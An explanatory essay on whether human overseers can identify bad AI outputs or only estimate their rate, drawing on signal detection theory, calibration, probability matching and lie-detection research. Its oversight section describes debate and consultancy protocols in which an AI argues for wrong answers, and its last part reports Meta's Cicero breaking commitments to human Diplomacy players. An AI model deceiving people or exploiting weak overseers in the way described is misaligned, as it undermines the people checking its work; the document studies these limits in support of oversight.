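# Can human overseers tell good AI outputs from bad ones, or only estimate how many are bad?

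## How can a rater be right about the rate and wrong about the cases?

Human overseers of AI check what it produces and reject what is false, harmful or deceptive. They may need to estimate how often a system goes wrong, and may also need to judge whether a particular answer is bad. Psychologists, meteorologists and AI researchers have each found that a person or a program can do one of these well and the other badly, and that the usual score, the percentage of correct judgements, is a poor measure of either.

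Take 1,000 answers from an AI system, of which 100 contain a fault. The true share of faulty answers, here 10%, is the base rate. A rater knows that about one answer in ten is bad but has no idea which, and so flags 100 of them at random. Random flags fall on faulty and sound answers in proportion to their numbers, which gives on average:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
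| Sound answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rater flags 10% of the answers and 10% are faulty, so the estimate of the rate is exactly right. But the flags are useless for filtering out faulty answers, because they miss 90 of the 100 faults and nine in ten of them are on sound answers. The rater still judges 820 of the 1,000 answers correctly, an accuracy of 82%, but someone who approved every answer without reading it would score 90%.

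When one output in ten is bad, flagging at random is less accurate than approving everything, because each flag replaces an approval that had a nine in ten chance of being right. In general, if b is the base rate of bad outputs, a rater who flags that share at random has an expected accuracy of b² + (1 − b)², while a rater who approves everything scores 1 − b. If one output in a hundred is bad, they score about 98% and 99%, although neither can tell which outputs are bad.

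American meteorologists argued over this arithmetic in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct, because tornadoes came on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. Percentage accuracy ranked Finley below a rule that takes no skill, even though he had real skill. Of his 100 tornado predictions, 28 were right, and about two would have been right if he had picked at random.

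### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory provides measures that avoid this. Psychologists first used it in experiments on perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection and the inspection of goods for defects among its later uses. In this theory, a rater feels some degree of suspicion about each AI answer. Faulty answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some sound answers look worse than some faulty ones. The rater flags any answer that arouses more suspicion than a set threshold, called the criterion.

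Two proportions describe the result:

Hit rate H = faulty answers flagged ÷ all faulty answers

False-alarm rate F = sound answers flagged ÷ all sound answers

Discrimination is the ability to give different judgements to faulty and sound answers, so it depends on how far H exceeds F. The standard measure, d-prime, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads of suspicion, in units of their standard deviation. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Then:

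d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

A d-prime of zero means the rater cannot tell good outputs from bad ones at all. A rater with a positive c is reluctant to flag outputs, while one with a negative c is inclined to flag them.

The third measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. It has a plainer meaning. Pick one faulty and one sound answer at random, and AUC is the chance that the rater finds the faulty one more suspicious, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, then:

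AUC = Φ(d-prime ÷ √2)

Here are four raters who judge the same 1,000 answers. The two checkers are invented, and the figures for the random flagger are averages.

| Rater | Flagged | Faults caught (of 100) | Sound answers flagged (of 900) | Accuracy | d-prime | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagger | 100 | 10 | 90 | 82% | 0 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | none | 0.50 |
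| Careful checker | 100 | 70 | 30 | 94% | 2.36 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Suspicious checker | 309 | 95 | 214 | 78% | 2.36 | −0.47 | 0.95 |

The random flagger and the careful checker both flag exactly as many answers as are actually bad. Any rater whose misses and false alarms are equal in number will do this, because the errors cancel in the total. The careful checker makes 30 of each and the random flagger makes 90 of each, but nobody could tell them apart from the total alone.

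The suspicious checker flags three times as many answers as are faulty and has the lowest accuracy in the table, below even the random flagger, yet separates good answers from bad exactly as well as the careful checker. The two differ only in their criterion for flagging. The suspicious checker catches 25 more faults but wrongly flags 184 more sound answers, and that trade is worthwhile if missing a fault does more harm than about seven needless rejections. Finley likewise forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, but his d-prime works out at about 2.1.

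Confusing sensitivity with the criterion leads to the wrong fix. Factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not help. The criterion can also change with how common faults are. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on checking identity cards, changing the share of fake cards moved the criterion but had no detectable effect on d-prime, the measure of sensitivity.

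The formula for d-prime assumes two bell curves of equal width. Yes-or-no verdicts alone are not enough to check that assumption, but graded ratings are, and an AUC computed from graded ratings does not need it. The formula also gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. This happens when a rater approves everything, and most researchers then set d-prime to zero.

Accuracy still misleads people who choose judges for AI systems. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 AI responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge missed 20 of the 83 violations and had an accuracy of 85%. The second missed 36 but had an accuracy of 90%, and a judge that approved everything would have scored 91.7%. Collot and colleagues prefer Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which does not change with the base rate. It is 0.61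 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second. J is an improvement on accuracy, but it still depends partly on how readily a judge flags responses, as well as on how well it tells violations from safe responses. The judges are closer on d-prime, at about 1.8 and 1.6, and much of the difference between them is that the first flags more readily.

### Calibrated and uninformative

The same problem arises when raters give probabilities instead of verdicts. A rater is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the answers they give a 30% chance of being faulty turn out to be faulty. A rater can meet this standard while knowing nothing about any single answer.

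The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a fault, 0 for none). Lower is better. In 1973 Murphy, the same meteorologist who later wrote up the Finley affair, split it into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

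The first step in computing them is to sort the N answers into groups by the probability that the rater gave. In group k, n is the number of answers, P is the stated probability and f is the share that proved faulty. As before, b is the base rate.

Reliability = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × (P − f)²

Resolution = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × (f − b)²

Uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Reliability measures calibration error, so it should be low despite its name. Resolution measures how much the actual share of faulty answers differs across the rater's groups, and should be high. Uncertainty depends only on the set of answers.

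A rater who says "10%" for each of the 1,000 answers puts them all in a single group, with P = 0.10 and f = 0.10, so reliability is zero, which is perfect. But f also equals b, so resolution is zero too. The Brier score is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which comes entirely from the uncertainty term. Siegert calls such a forecaster "uninformed".

Suppose instead that the careful checker says "70%" for the 100 flagged answers and "3.3%" for the other 900. Those are the true shares of faults in the two groups, so calibration is again perfect, but resolution is now 0.04 and the score falls to 0.05. If the same checker were overconfident and said "100%" and "0%", reliability would worsen to 0.01 and the score would rise to 0.06. Resolution would stay at 0.04 because the checker would still sort the answers into the same two groups.

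Anyone with a record of past results can correct the overconfident checker's ratings by relabelling "100%" as 70% and "0%" as 3.3%, but no relabelling helps the rater who always says 10%. Zhu and Ebert give the general rule for forecasts that statistical correction can in principle fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that a language model can likewise be perfectly calibrated yet unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

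Someone who has no information about individual cases is right to give the base rate every time. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a psychology experiment on how people judge their own performance, notes that a person who must predict success before each trial, in conditions that do not change, does best to work out an average success rate and repeat it.

### Three findings that go by the name of matching

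Researchers can use quite different evidence to report that human judgements "match" reality. Strict rate matching means that the share of cases a rater flags is close to the base rate, as it is for the random flagger.

Matching average confidence to actual accuracy is different from matching the rate of bad outputs, because it concerns what people believe about their own performance. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people who predicted the results of games each week were right 60.6% of the time and expected to be right 58.7% of the time. These averages pool overconfident and underconfident people, whose errors cancel, and they don't show whether anyone knew which predictions were likely to be wrong. A rater can also match the rate without matching confidence to accuracy. Someone who flagged the right share of outputs at random and felt sure of every verdict would be 100% confident and 82%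 right.

A person's final accuracy can also match that of the AI advising them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people without specialist knowledge answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a language model's answer and explanation. Participants got 51% right with one model, which itself got 52%, and 45% with another, which got 47%. The most likely reason is that they chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses. Deference means accepting an AI's answer because the AI is usually right, without assessing the case, and someone who always defers will match the AI's accuracy. The rater in the table who approves everything, for example, ends up with answers that are 90% correct because 90% of the AI's answers were correct. Deference can be sensible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows in a mathematical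 model that someone who performs at chance should always defer, and that the pair is then exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

The make-up of a test set can also make the share of answers a participant flags match the share that are faulty. If half the answers are faulty, a participant who flips a coin for each one will flag about half, and will seem to have used the base rate without having looked at the answers. A participant who assumes that the test is balanced will get the same result. The multiple-choice sets that Steyvers and colleagues used were close to balanced. The two models were right on 55% and 50% of the questions, because the researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence.

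Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad outputs are a fair way to measure discrimination. On these sets, accuracy equals ½ + (H − F) ÷ 2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, so flipping a coin and approving everything both score 50%. But such sets provide almost no evidence that people know the rate of bad outputs. To test that, an experimenter has to vary the base rate and see whether the share of outputs flagged follows it.

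### Where oversight of AI comes in

The difference between estimating how many outputs are bad and identifying which ones are matters most when the checker is weaker than the system. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges, whether people or smaller models, supervise more capable AI systems. This is difficult because, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the methods must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

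Sandwiching is a way to test such methods now. Researchers choose a task on which the AI does better than non-experts, but experts can still grade the answers. The non-experts use the AI, and the experts' grades show whether the non-experts learned to rely on it only when it was right.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The exchange is meant to narrow a hard question to a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. This fixes the base rate of wrong answers at 50%, so the judge's accuracy reflects how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer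 to defend, so the base rate is the AI's own error rate, and a judge who always agrees will look as accurate as the AI.

It is unclear how far these methods can be extended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that debate and similar techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

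The claim to test is that people who check AI outputs tend to get the overall share of bad ones about right but are poor at identifying which ones are bad. Either part can be false while the other is true, as the suspicious checker and the random flagger show, so each needs its own evidence. Evidence that checkers get the rate right would be a flagged share that stays close to the base rate in sets that are not evenly split between good and bad outputs. Measuring how well they identify individual bad outputs requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, or an AUC.

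## Where does a correct rate come from, if not from the cases?

The rater who flagged 100 of 1,000 answers at random already knew that about one answer in ten was faulty. Real raters may remember how often similar answers went wrong before, be told the rate, or learn it from feedback on whether each verdict was right. They can learn the rate in any of these ways without getting better at judging whether a particular answer is faulty.

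Past experience doesn't always give people the right rate. In *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, Helm (2023) asked 200 UK adults what percentage of rape allegations are false. The average answer was 14.5% and the median was 10%, while the better-supported estimates Helm cites range from 2% to 10%. Nobody can measure the rate exactly, because an allegation that investigators cannot prove may still be true.

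The way a rate is worded also affects how people use it. In a second study, Helm told some participants that 4–8% of allegations of child sexual assault are false and told others that 92–96% are true, which is the same information. Compared with people who heard neither figure, those who heard the rate of true allegations believed the complainant more, relative to the defendant, while those who heard the rate of false allegations believed the complainant less.

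### Matching the rate costs accuracy

Suppose a rater knows the rate and nothing else. Psychologists have studied this situation for decades by asking people to guess, hundreds of times, whether a ball will appear on the left or the right of a screen. If it appears on the left 70% of the time, in random order, the best policy is to guess "left" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess "left" on about 70% of trials and "right" on the other 30%, which is called probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* shows that matchers can expect to be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

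For the same reason, flagging AI answers at random does worse than approving everything. If the more common answer is right with probability p, matching lowers accuracy by (1 − p)(2p − 1) compared with always giving that answer. This loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75. If a missed fault does far more harm than a needless rejection, a rater who knows nothing about the individual cases may do best to flag all of them. But a random mixture of flags and approvals never does better than the better of two policies, flagging everything or approving everything.

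Many people match their guesses to the odds, even when they know the odds exactly. Rubinstein (2002) told students the mix of colours in a deck of cards and asked them to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes, imagining a prize for each correct guess. Green was the most common colour, so the best answer was five greens. Only 42% of one class and 38% of another gave that answer, and about 30% of the students roughly matched their guesses to the mix of colours. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) also found strong evidence of matching when real money was at stake.

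One explanation, from *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, is that people answer an easier question than the one asked. If a light is green three times in four, they expect three greens in the next four trials, so they guess green three times. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* puts more weight on people trying out the less rewarding option and reacting to recent outcomes. But Peebles and Street (2024), in *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection*, cite Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy's *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* among the evidence that people who get feedback move from matching towards always giving the more common answer.

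The share of outputs a rater flags is therefore an unreliable guide to what the rater knows. If two raters know the rate equally well, one who matches will flag the right share, while one who approves everything because most outputs are good will flag none and be right more often. To learn what rate a rater believes, an experimenter has to ask directly as well as count the flags.

### The Adaptive Lie Detector account

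Raters usually have some information about the individual case too, and psychologists have studied how people combine it with a general rate most closely in lie detection. People in these experiments tend to judge more statements to be true than really are, a tendency called truth bias. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies.

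Street (2015) proposed that this is an informed guess, whereas some researchers took it as a sign of gullibility. The Adaptive Lie Detector account (ALIED) distinguishes individuating information from context-general information. Individuating information, such as a confession or the amount of detail in a story, bears on the particular statement. Context-general information, such as the belief that salespeople often lie, holds across many statements. According to the account, people rely more on context when the individuating information reveals less. Raters usually lean towards belief because most people are honest most of the time and liars give few reliable signs, but the account predicts that raters will lean towards disbelief where they expect lies.

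Street points out that even a sensible guess from context goes wrong if the rater's belief about the rate is wrong. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports that earlier research linked higher general trust to more truth bias, the tendency to believe what others say, but not to better lie detection.

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested the account with invented players, so that they could control how informative each cue was. They recruited 80 people and excluded two who did not finish. The participants believed that over 450 people had played a trivia game in which they could cheat, and that all of them had later denied cheating. Any player who had cheated was therefore lying.

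In training, participants saw one cue for each player and judged whether the player was lying. The cue was about the pitch of the voice, the expressiveness of the face, silences in mid-sentence, or the use of words such as "I" and "me". After each judgement they learned whether they were right, and a bar chart showed the running totals of liars and truth-tellers. For each cue, a fixed share of the players showing it told the truth, between 20% and 80%. A share of 80% meant the cue pointed to honesty, 20% meant it pointed to lying, and 50% meant it was useless. Participants had 40 trials with each of their four cues, and half of the players in training were liars.

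The researchers then told one group that the game had been hard, so most players must have cheated. They told the other group that it had been easy, so most players had been honest. Both groups judged 80 more players, this time without feedback.

When the cue was useless, the group that expected lies judged 41% of players truthful and the group that expected honesty judged 67% truthful. The gap shrank as the cues became more informative in either direction, which ALIED predicts. Across all the cues, the two groups judged 41% and 57% of players truthful, respectively.

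Street and colleagues also asked what percentage of players in the test had cheated. On average, the first group's answers implied that 41.5% of players were honest, and the second group's implied 55.5%. Both figures are within two percentage points of the share of players that the group had judged truthful, though some people may have worked out their estimate from the verdicts they had just given. The difference between the groups came from a single remark about how difficult the game was.

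### The formula behind the trade-off

Street and colleagues modelled these judgements with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let V be the value of the cue and C the share of players that the rater expects to be honest. Then:

Share judged truthful = (V × C) ÷ [V × C + (1 − V) × (1 − C)]

Participants had no exact figure for C, so the researchers estimated it from the judgements. It was about 0.60 for the group that expected honesty, and so 0.40 for the group that expected lies. When the cue is useless, V is 0.5 and cancels out, leaving C, so the formula gives 60% truth judgements in one group and 40% in the other. When V is 0.8, it gives 86% and 73%. The gap therefore falls from 20 points to 13, and it would disappear with a perfect cue.

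The right-hand side of the formula is the probability that a player is honest. Using it as the share of truth judgements assumes probability matching, meaning that raters say "truth" in proportion to that probability. A rater trying to be right as often as possible would instead say "truth" whenever the probability was above one half. With a useless cue in the easy-game group, that rater would say "truth" every time.

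The assumption helps explain how a rater can get the rate right but be poor at telling who is honest. Suppose 60 of 100 players are honest, and a matcher knows this but has no useful cues. The matcher says "truth" 60 times, which is the right number, but picks the players at random. If the matcher had better cues and knew how reliable they were, its choice of players would improve but the total wouldn't change, because correct probabilities average out to the true rate whether they are all 60% or are spread between 5% and 95%.

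It is less certain that people do this calculation in their heads. Street and colleagues compared the formula with a simpler model in which raters use whichever is more informative, the cue or the context, and ignore the other. The formula fitted the group averages somewhat better, with a typical error of 6.8 points against 9.4. But the two models did about equally well at predicting individuals whose data the researchers had left out, with typical errors of 26 and 28 points. Peebles and Street later reproduced the group averages closely with a simulation of memory, in which context makes some past examples easier to recall than others. They tuned three settings to fit the same data, so the simulation shows that memory could produce the effect but is not a second test of the theory.

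### Giving raters the wrong rate

The trivia players existed only as one-line descriptions. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, used videos of real people who described visiting a holiday destination, some truthfully and some not. They told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful. In fact every group saw equal numbers of truths and lies. Street (2013), in *Lie Detection*, a doctoral thesis, gives the results for the 83 student raters, from which d-prime can be calculated:

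| Stated share of honest speakers | Truths believed | Lies believed | All statements believed | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 41% | 48% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 67% | 42% | 55% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 79% | 66% | 72% | 0.39 |

Raters who expected 80% honesty believed far more statements than the other two groups, including far more lies. By the thesis's own measure, all three groups told truths from lies better than chance, with no reliable difference between them. The false information mainly changed how readily raters believed a statement.

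The group that came closest to the true rate of 50% was also the most wary. These raters had heard that four speakers in five would lie, yet they believed 48% of the statements. Their false expectation of lies offset their tendency to believe people. Anyone who saw only the 48% might have concluded that these raters had a good sense of how common lying was.

Raters also judged each video continuously as it played. Those who expected lies leaned towards disbelief while watching, but not in their final verdicts. Street suggests that speakers may become more convincing as they go on, or that raters may go back to expecting honesty because most conversations in their lives have been honest. Street also concedes that raters who hear an exact percentage may answer as they think the experimenter wants. They did not copy the percentages, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

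### Is belief a guess or a default?

The drift back towards belief fits a rival theory better. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger the thought of a lie does not even occur to them. Levine agrees with Street that truth bias is useful because most communication is honest, but they disagree about whether people start from belief or arrive at it from what they know of the context. Levine and Street (2024) compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*.

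Evidence of a tendency to disbelieve does not clearly decide between ALIED and truth-default theory. ALIED predicts this tendency wherever people expect lies and have little else to go on, while Levine reports never having seen it in his own experimental data. It did appear in the trivia study, where 41% of judgements were "truth" when the cue was useless. In the video study, raters who had heard that 80% of the speakers would lie showed it in their running judgements but not in their final verdicts. But a defender of truth-default theory can reply that "most players cheated" is itself a trigger. Street objects that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes people say "lie" can count as one after the fact.

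A better test uses the relation between accuracy and the true rate. Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed a simple formula, which Levine sets out in *Deception and Deception Detection*:

Accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

People with a truth bias judge truths more accurately than lies, so their accuracy rises with the share of honest messages. A person with no suspicion believes every message, so their accuracy equals the share of honest messages. Street predicts that when raters expect lies and the cues are weak, accuracy will instead rise with the share of lies. Under truth-default theory, as Street reads it, accuracy should still fall as the share of lies rises.

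Putting the video study's results into the formula gives rough estimates of how accuracy would change if the true share of honest speakers rose from 20% to 80%. It would rise from 43% to 70% for raters who expected 80% honesty, and fall from 58% to 56% for raters who expected 20% honesty. Expecting lies therefore only slightly reversed the relation between the share of honest speakers and accuracy, and ALIED requires a larger reversal.

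Another approach is to let people decline to guess. If many truth judgements are guesses, an "unsure" button should remove some of the bias. In a thesis, Street found that it did when raters gave running judgements, but that when they gave one verdict at the end, the button increased the bias because raters chose "lie" less often.

None of these experiments tests Levine's claim that lies don't usually come to mind, since a rater who has to choose between "lie" and "truth" is already thinking about lies. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether people consider deception before anyone asks about it. This matters for AI because a person hired to check outputs, unlike an ordinary user, has been prompted to doubt them. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies the theory to ordinary users, starting from students who handed in references that an AI had made up. People may not default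 to belief everywhere, however. *Extending Truth-Default Theory to Misinformation* notes that findings on misinformation challenge the claim that people are truth-biased.

### Changing the rate without telling the raters

Street's experiments changed what raters believed about the rate. To test whether raters can infer the rate from the cases themselves, an experimenter has to change the true rate without telling them. For example, separate groups could check sets of AI answers in which 10%, 30% or 50% are faulty. They would get no feedback, since feedback would reveal the rate.

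How far the verdicts should move depends on discrimination. If a rater's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F stay the same while the base rate b changes, then:

Share flagged = F + b × (H − F)

Someone who flags 10% of answers at random has a hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (F) of 10%, so they flag 10% of answers however many are faulty. The careful checker from the earlier example, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, also flags 10% of answers when 10% are faulty, but only 23% when 30% are faulty. To flag 30%, the checker would have to notice that faults had become more common and start flagging on weaker evidence.

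If people with typical lie-detection ability keep believing 61% of truths and 53% of lies, raising the share of honest statements from 10% to 90% would raise the share they believe only from 54% to 60%. That share would be close to the true rate if a little over half the statements were honest, but far from it if very few or nearly all were.

Lie-detection experiments have seldom been able to show this, because they nearly always use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls the even split "ubiquitous". *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, comes closest to a test. It varied the share of lies in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, and in all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages.

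The Park–Levine formula predicts this straight line for raters whose tendency to believe stays the same whatever the true rate. Raters who matched the true rate by guessing would have been least accurate at an even split and more accurate towards both ends. The straight line therefore suggests that these raters did not adjust to the rate, but accuracy is only indirect evidence. The share of messages they believed at each rate would show directly whether they adjusted. People may adjust more in other tasks. In the identity-card experiment described earlier, changing the share of fakes did shift the criterion, but such a shift does not necessarily make the share of cards flagged match the share that are fake.

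## Can people tell lies from truths, whether a person or an AI is speaking?

Psychologists have studied for decades how well people detect lies. In most experiments, some people tell the truth, others lie, and judges who have never met them say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 of these studies, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 speakers in real time, without training or a polygraph. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so they caught 47% of the lies.

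Usually half the statements were lies, so chance accuracy was 50%. Judges correctly called 47% of the lies lies (the hit rate) and wrongly called 39% of the truths lies (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d-prime of about 0.20 and an AUC of about 0.56. Overall they called 43% of the statements lies, which is within seven points of the true share, but on an evenly split test random guessing would have come closer.

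Bond and DePaulo were reluctant to conclude that people cannot detect lies. They also divided the judges' average margin over chance by the spread of scores in each study, which gave a d of about 0.40 (this is not d-prime). That is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists have pooled in this way. The two descriptions are compatible because judges beat chance reliably, but by very little.

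Experience seems to make people almost no better at spotting lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives Bond and DePaulo's averages as 54.5% for people whose work should have taught them to spot lies, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices. Individuals also differ little in ability. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* summarises another meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which covered 247 samples and put the internal consistency of judges' ability at 0.13, where 1 is perfect. A judge's success on some statements is therefore a poor predictor of the same judge's success on others.

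People can easily look like expert lie-catchers by luck. *Deception Detection*, in Science News, describes a well-known study in which about 500 Secret Service agents, polygraph examiners and judges watched ten one-minute clips. If they had all guessed at random, about 27 of them would have got at least eight right. Anyone hoping to hire the best lie-catchers would therefore need to test candidates many times.

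### When lies are rare

The Park–Levine formula from the previous section predicts how the same judges would score at other lie rates, if their habits stayed the same:

Accuracy with 50% lies = (0.61 × 0.5) + (0.47 × 0.5) = 54%

Accuracy with 10% lies = (0.61 × 0.9) + (0.47 × 0.1) = 59.6%

Accuracy rises by almost six points although the judges are no better at telling lies from truths.

If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, these judges would flag 47 of the lies and 351 of the truths. They would flag about four times as many statements as there are lies, and only 12% of their flags would be correct, compared with 10% for flags placed at random.

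That calculation assumes judges don't become more trusting when lies are rare, which fits the experiments by Levine, Clare and colleagues. But people who know each other, and know how often people in their position lie, might adjust their trust better.

### Lies between Diplomacy players

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues ran twelve online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Nobody can win without allies, so players spend most of the game negotiating, and sooner or later they betray someone. Some of the games lasted a month, and the average player had already played more than fifty. Senders marked each message as truthful or a lie before it went out, and receivers then marked whether they believed it. Players chose for themselves when to lie. They were paid for winning, and the most successful liar earned a small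 bonus.

In nine of the games, which the researchers used to train lie-detecting programs, players exchanged 13,132 messages. Senders marked 591 as lies, or 4.5%, and receivers suspected 566, or 4.3%. Taken alone, those totals suggest an excellent sense of how common lying was. But if suspicion had nothing to do with which messages were lies, the two groups would still overlap by chance:

Expected overlap = 591 × 566 ÷ 13,132 ≈ 25 messages

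The real overlap would show whether the players were guessing, but Peskov and colleagues plot it in a chart without giving the number. They report only that receivers seldom suspected the right messages, which would be true whether the overlap was 25 or 100.

Two other games, which the researchers kept back for testing the programs, give a clearer answer. They contained 2,475 messages, of which 207 were lies, and the receivers caught 42. The paper's best-known result, a human F1 score of 22.5 for lies, describes these two games and not the other nine. F1 combines the share of lies caught with the share of suspicions that were correct. As a percentage:

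F1 = 100 × 2 × lies caught ÷ (actual lies + suspected lies)

The receivers caught 42 of the 207 actual lies, or 20%. Their score of 22.5 implies that they suspected about 166 messages, so they must have missed 165 lies and wrongly suspected about 124 truths. These 289 or so errors give an accuracy of 88.3% over all messages, which the paper mistakenly reports as the share of lies that people spot. A player who believed every message would have had an accuracy of 91.6%.

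The receivers caught 42 lies, three times the roughly 14 they would have caught by placing their 166 suspicions at random. If the messages were independent, that would be about eight standard deviations above chance. They are not independent, because one betrayal can involve several lies to the same victim, and there were only two games. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the players were doing better than guessing, though they were still weak at spotting lies. If players in the nine training games also caught 20% of lies, the overlap there would be about 120 messages, not 25.

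The players' d-prime is about 0.77, well above the laboratory figure of 0.20. The low F1 score obscures this because F1, unlike d-prime, depends heavily on how rare lies are. Of the messages the players suspected, a quarter were lies, compared with 8.4% of all messages.

The evidence that players knew the rate of lying is less consistent than the totals for the nine games suggest. In the two test games, players suspected 6.7% of messages when 8.4% were lies, which is still fairly close. In one game that Peskov and colleagues examine in detail, senders marked 8% of messages as lies but receivers suspected only 3%. The pooled totals may agree partly because trusting and suspicious groups of players cancel each other out.

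Receivers were best at catching specific lies. Half of the lies that both they and the best program caught contained the word "support", the game's term for helping another player's move. Receivers could also catch a lie by asking a third player about it. They tended to miss lies in the form of long apologies and promises of lasting alliance, which gave them nothing to check. The best program caught 38 lies, only ten of which the receivers had also caught, so together they caught 70 of the 207.

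### Suspecting an AI player

Cicero is a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero controlled the remaining countries. The people knew they would face a program but not which countries it was playing. As in the earlier study, they marked their own lies and the messages they suspected. These games were much faster, at ten minutes a turn and about three hours a game.

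The messages that people sent each other give a second test of human lie detection. Of 2,276 such messages, 45 were lies. Receivers suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were lies. Picking 162 messages at random would catch about three lies on average, and five or more roughly one time in five.

| Setting | Actual lies | Suspected lies | Lies caught | Truths suspected | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
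| Laboratory average | usually 50% | 43% | 47% | 39% | 0.20 |
| Diplomacy, two test games | 8.4% | 6.7% | 20% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Diplomacy with Cicero, messages between people | 2.0% | 7.1% | 11% | 7.0% | 0.25 |

Players in the Cicero games also misjudged how common lies were, suspecting more than three times as many messages as there were lies. Knowing that a program was in the game may have put them on guard, and they had little time to check what anyone told them. They could also mark a wider range of behaviour as lying than players in the earlier study could, including hedging about an alliance. The games contained too few lies to show that these players were worse at catching them than the earlier ones. They caught five of 45, which is low for people who normally catch 20%, but not remarkably so.

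People suspected 14.4% of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. We don't know whether they suspected the right ones, because there are no labels for Cicero's lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to turn messages into moves, then compared what each player promised with what they did. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

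People were more suspicious of the more reliable speaker, if broken promises are a fair measure of reliability. But the measure is rough. Only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It also could not check vague promises of friendship, and speakers can deceive without breaking a promise.

The same players were good at working out who was a program. Their average score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after one turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. They may have treated the speaker's identity as a reason for suspicion when the message contained few clues, as Street's account of context would predict. That habit would be unhelpful for oversight, since a person checking AI outputs already knows that an AI wrote all of them.

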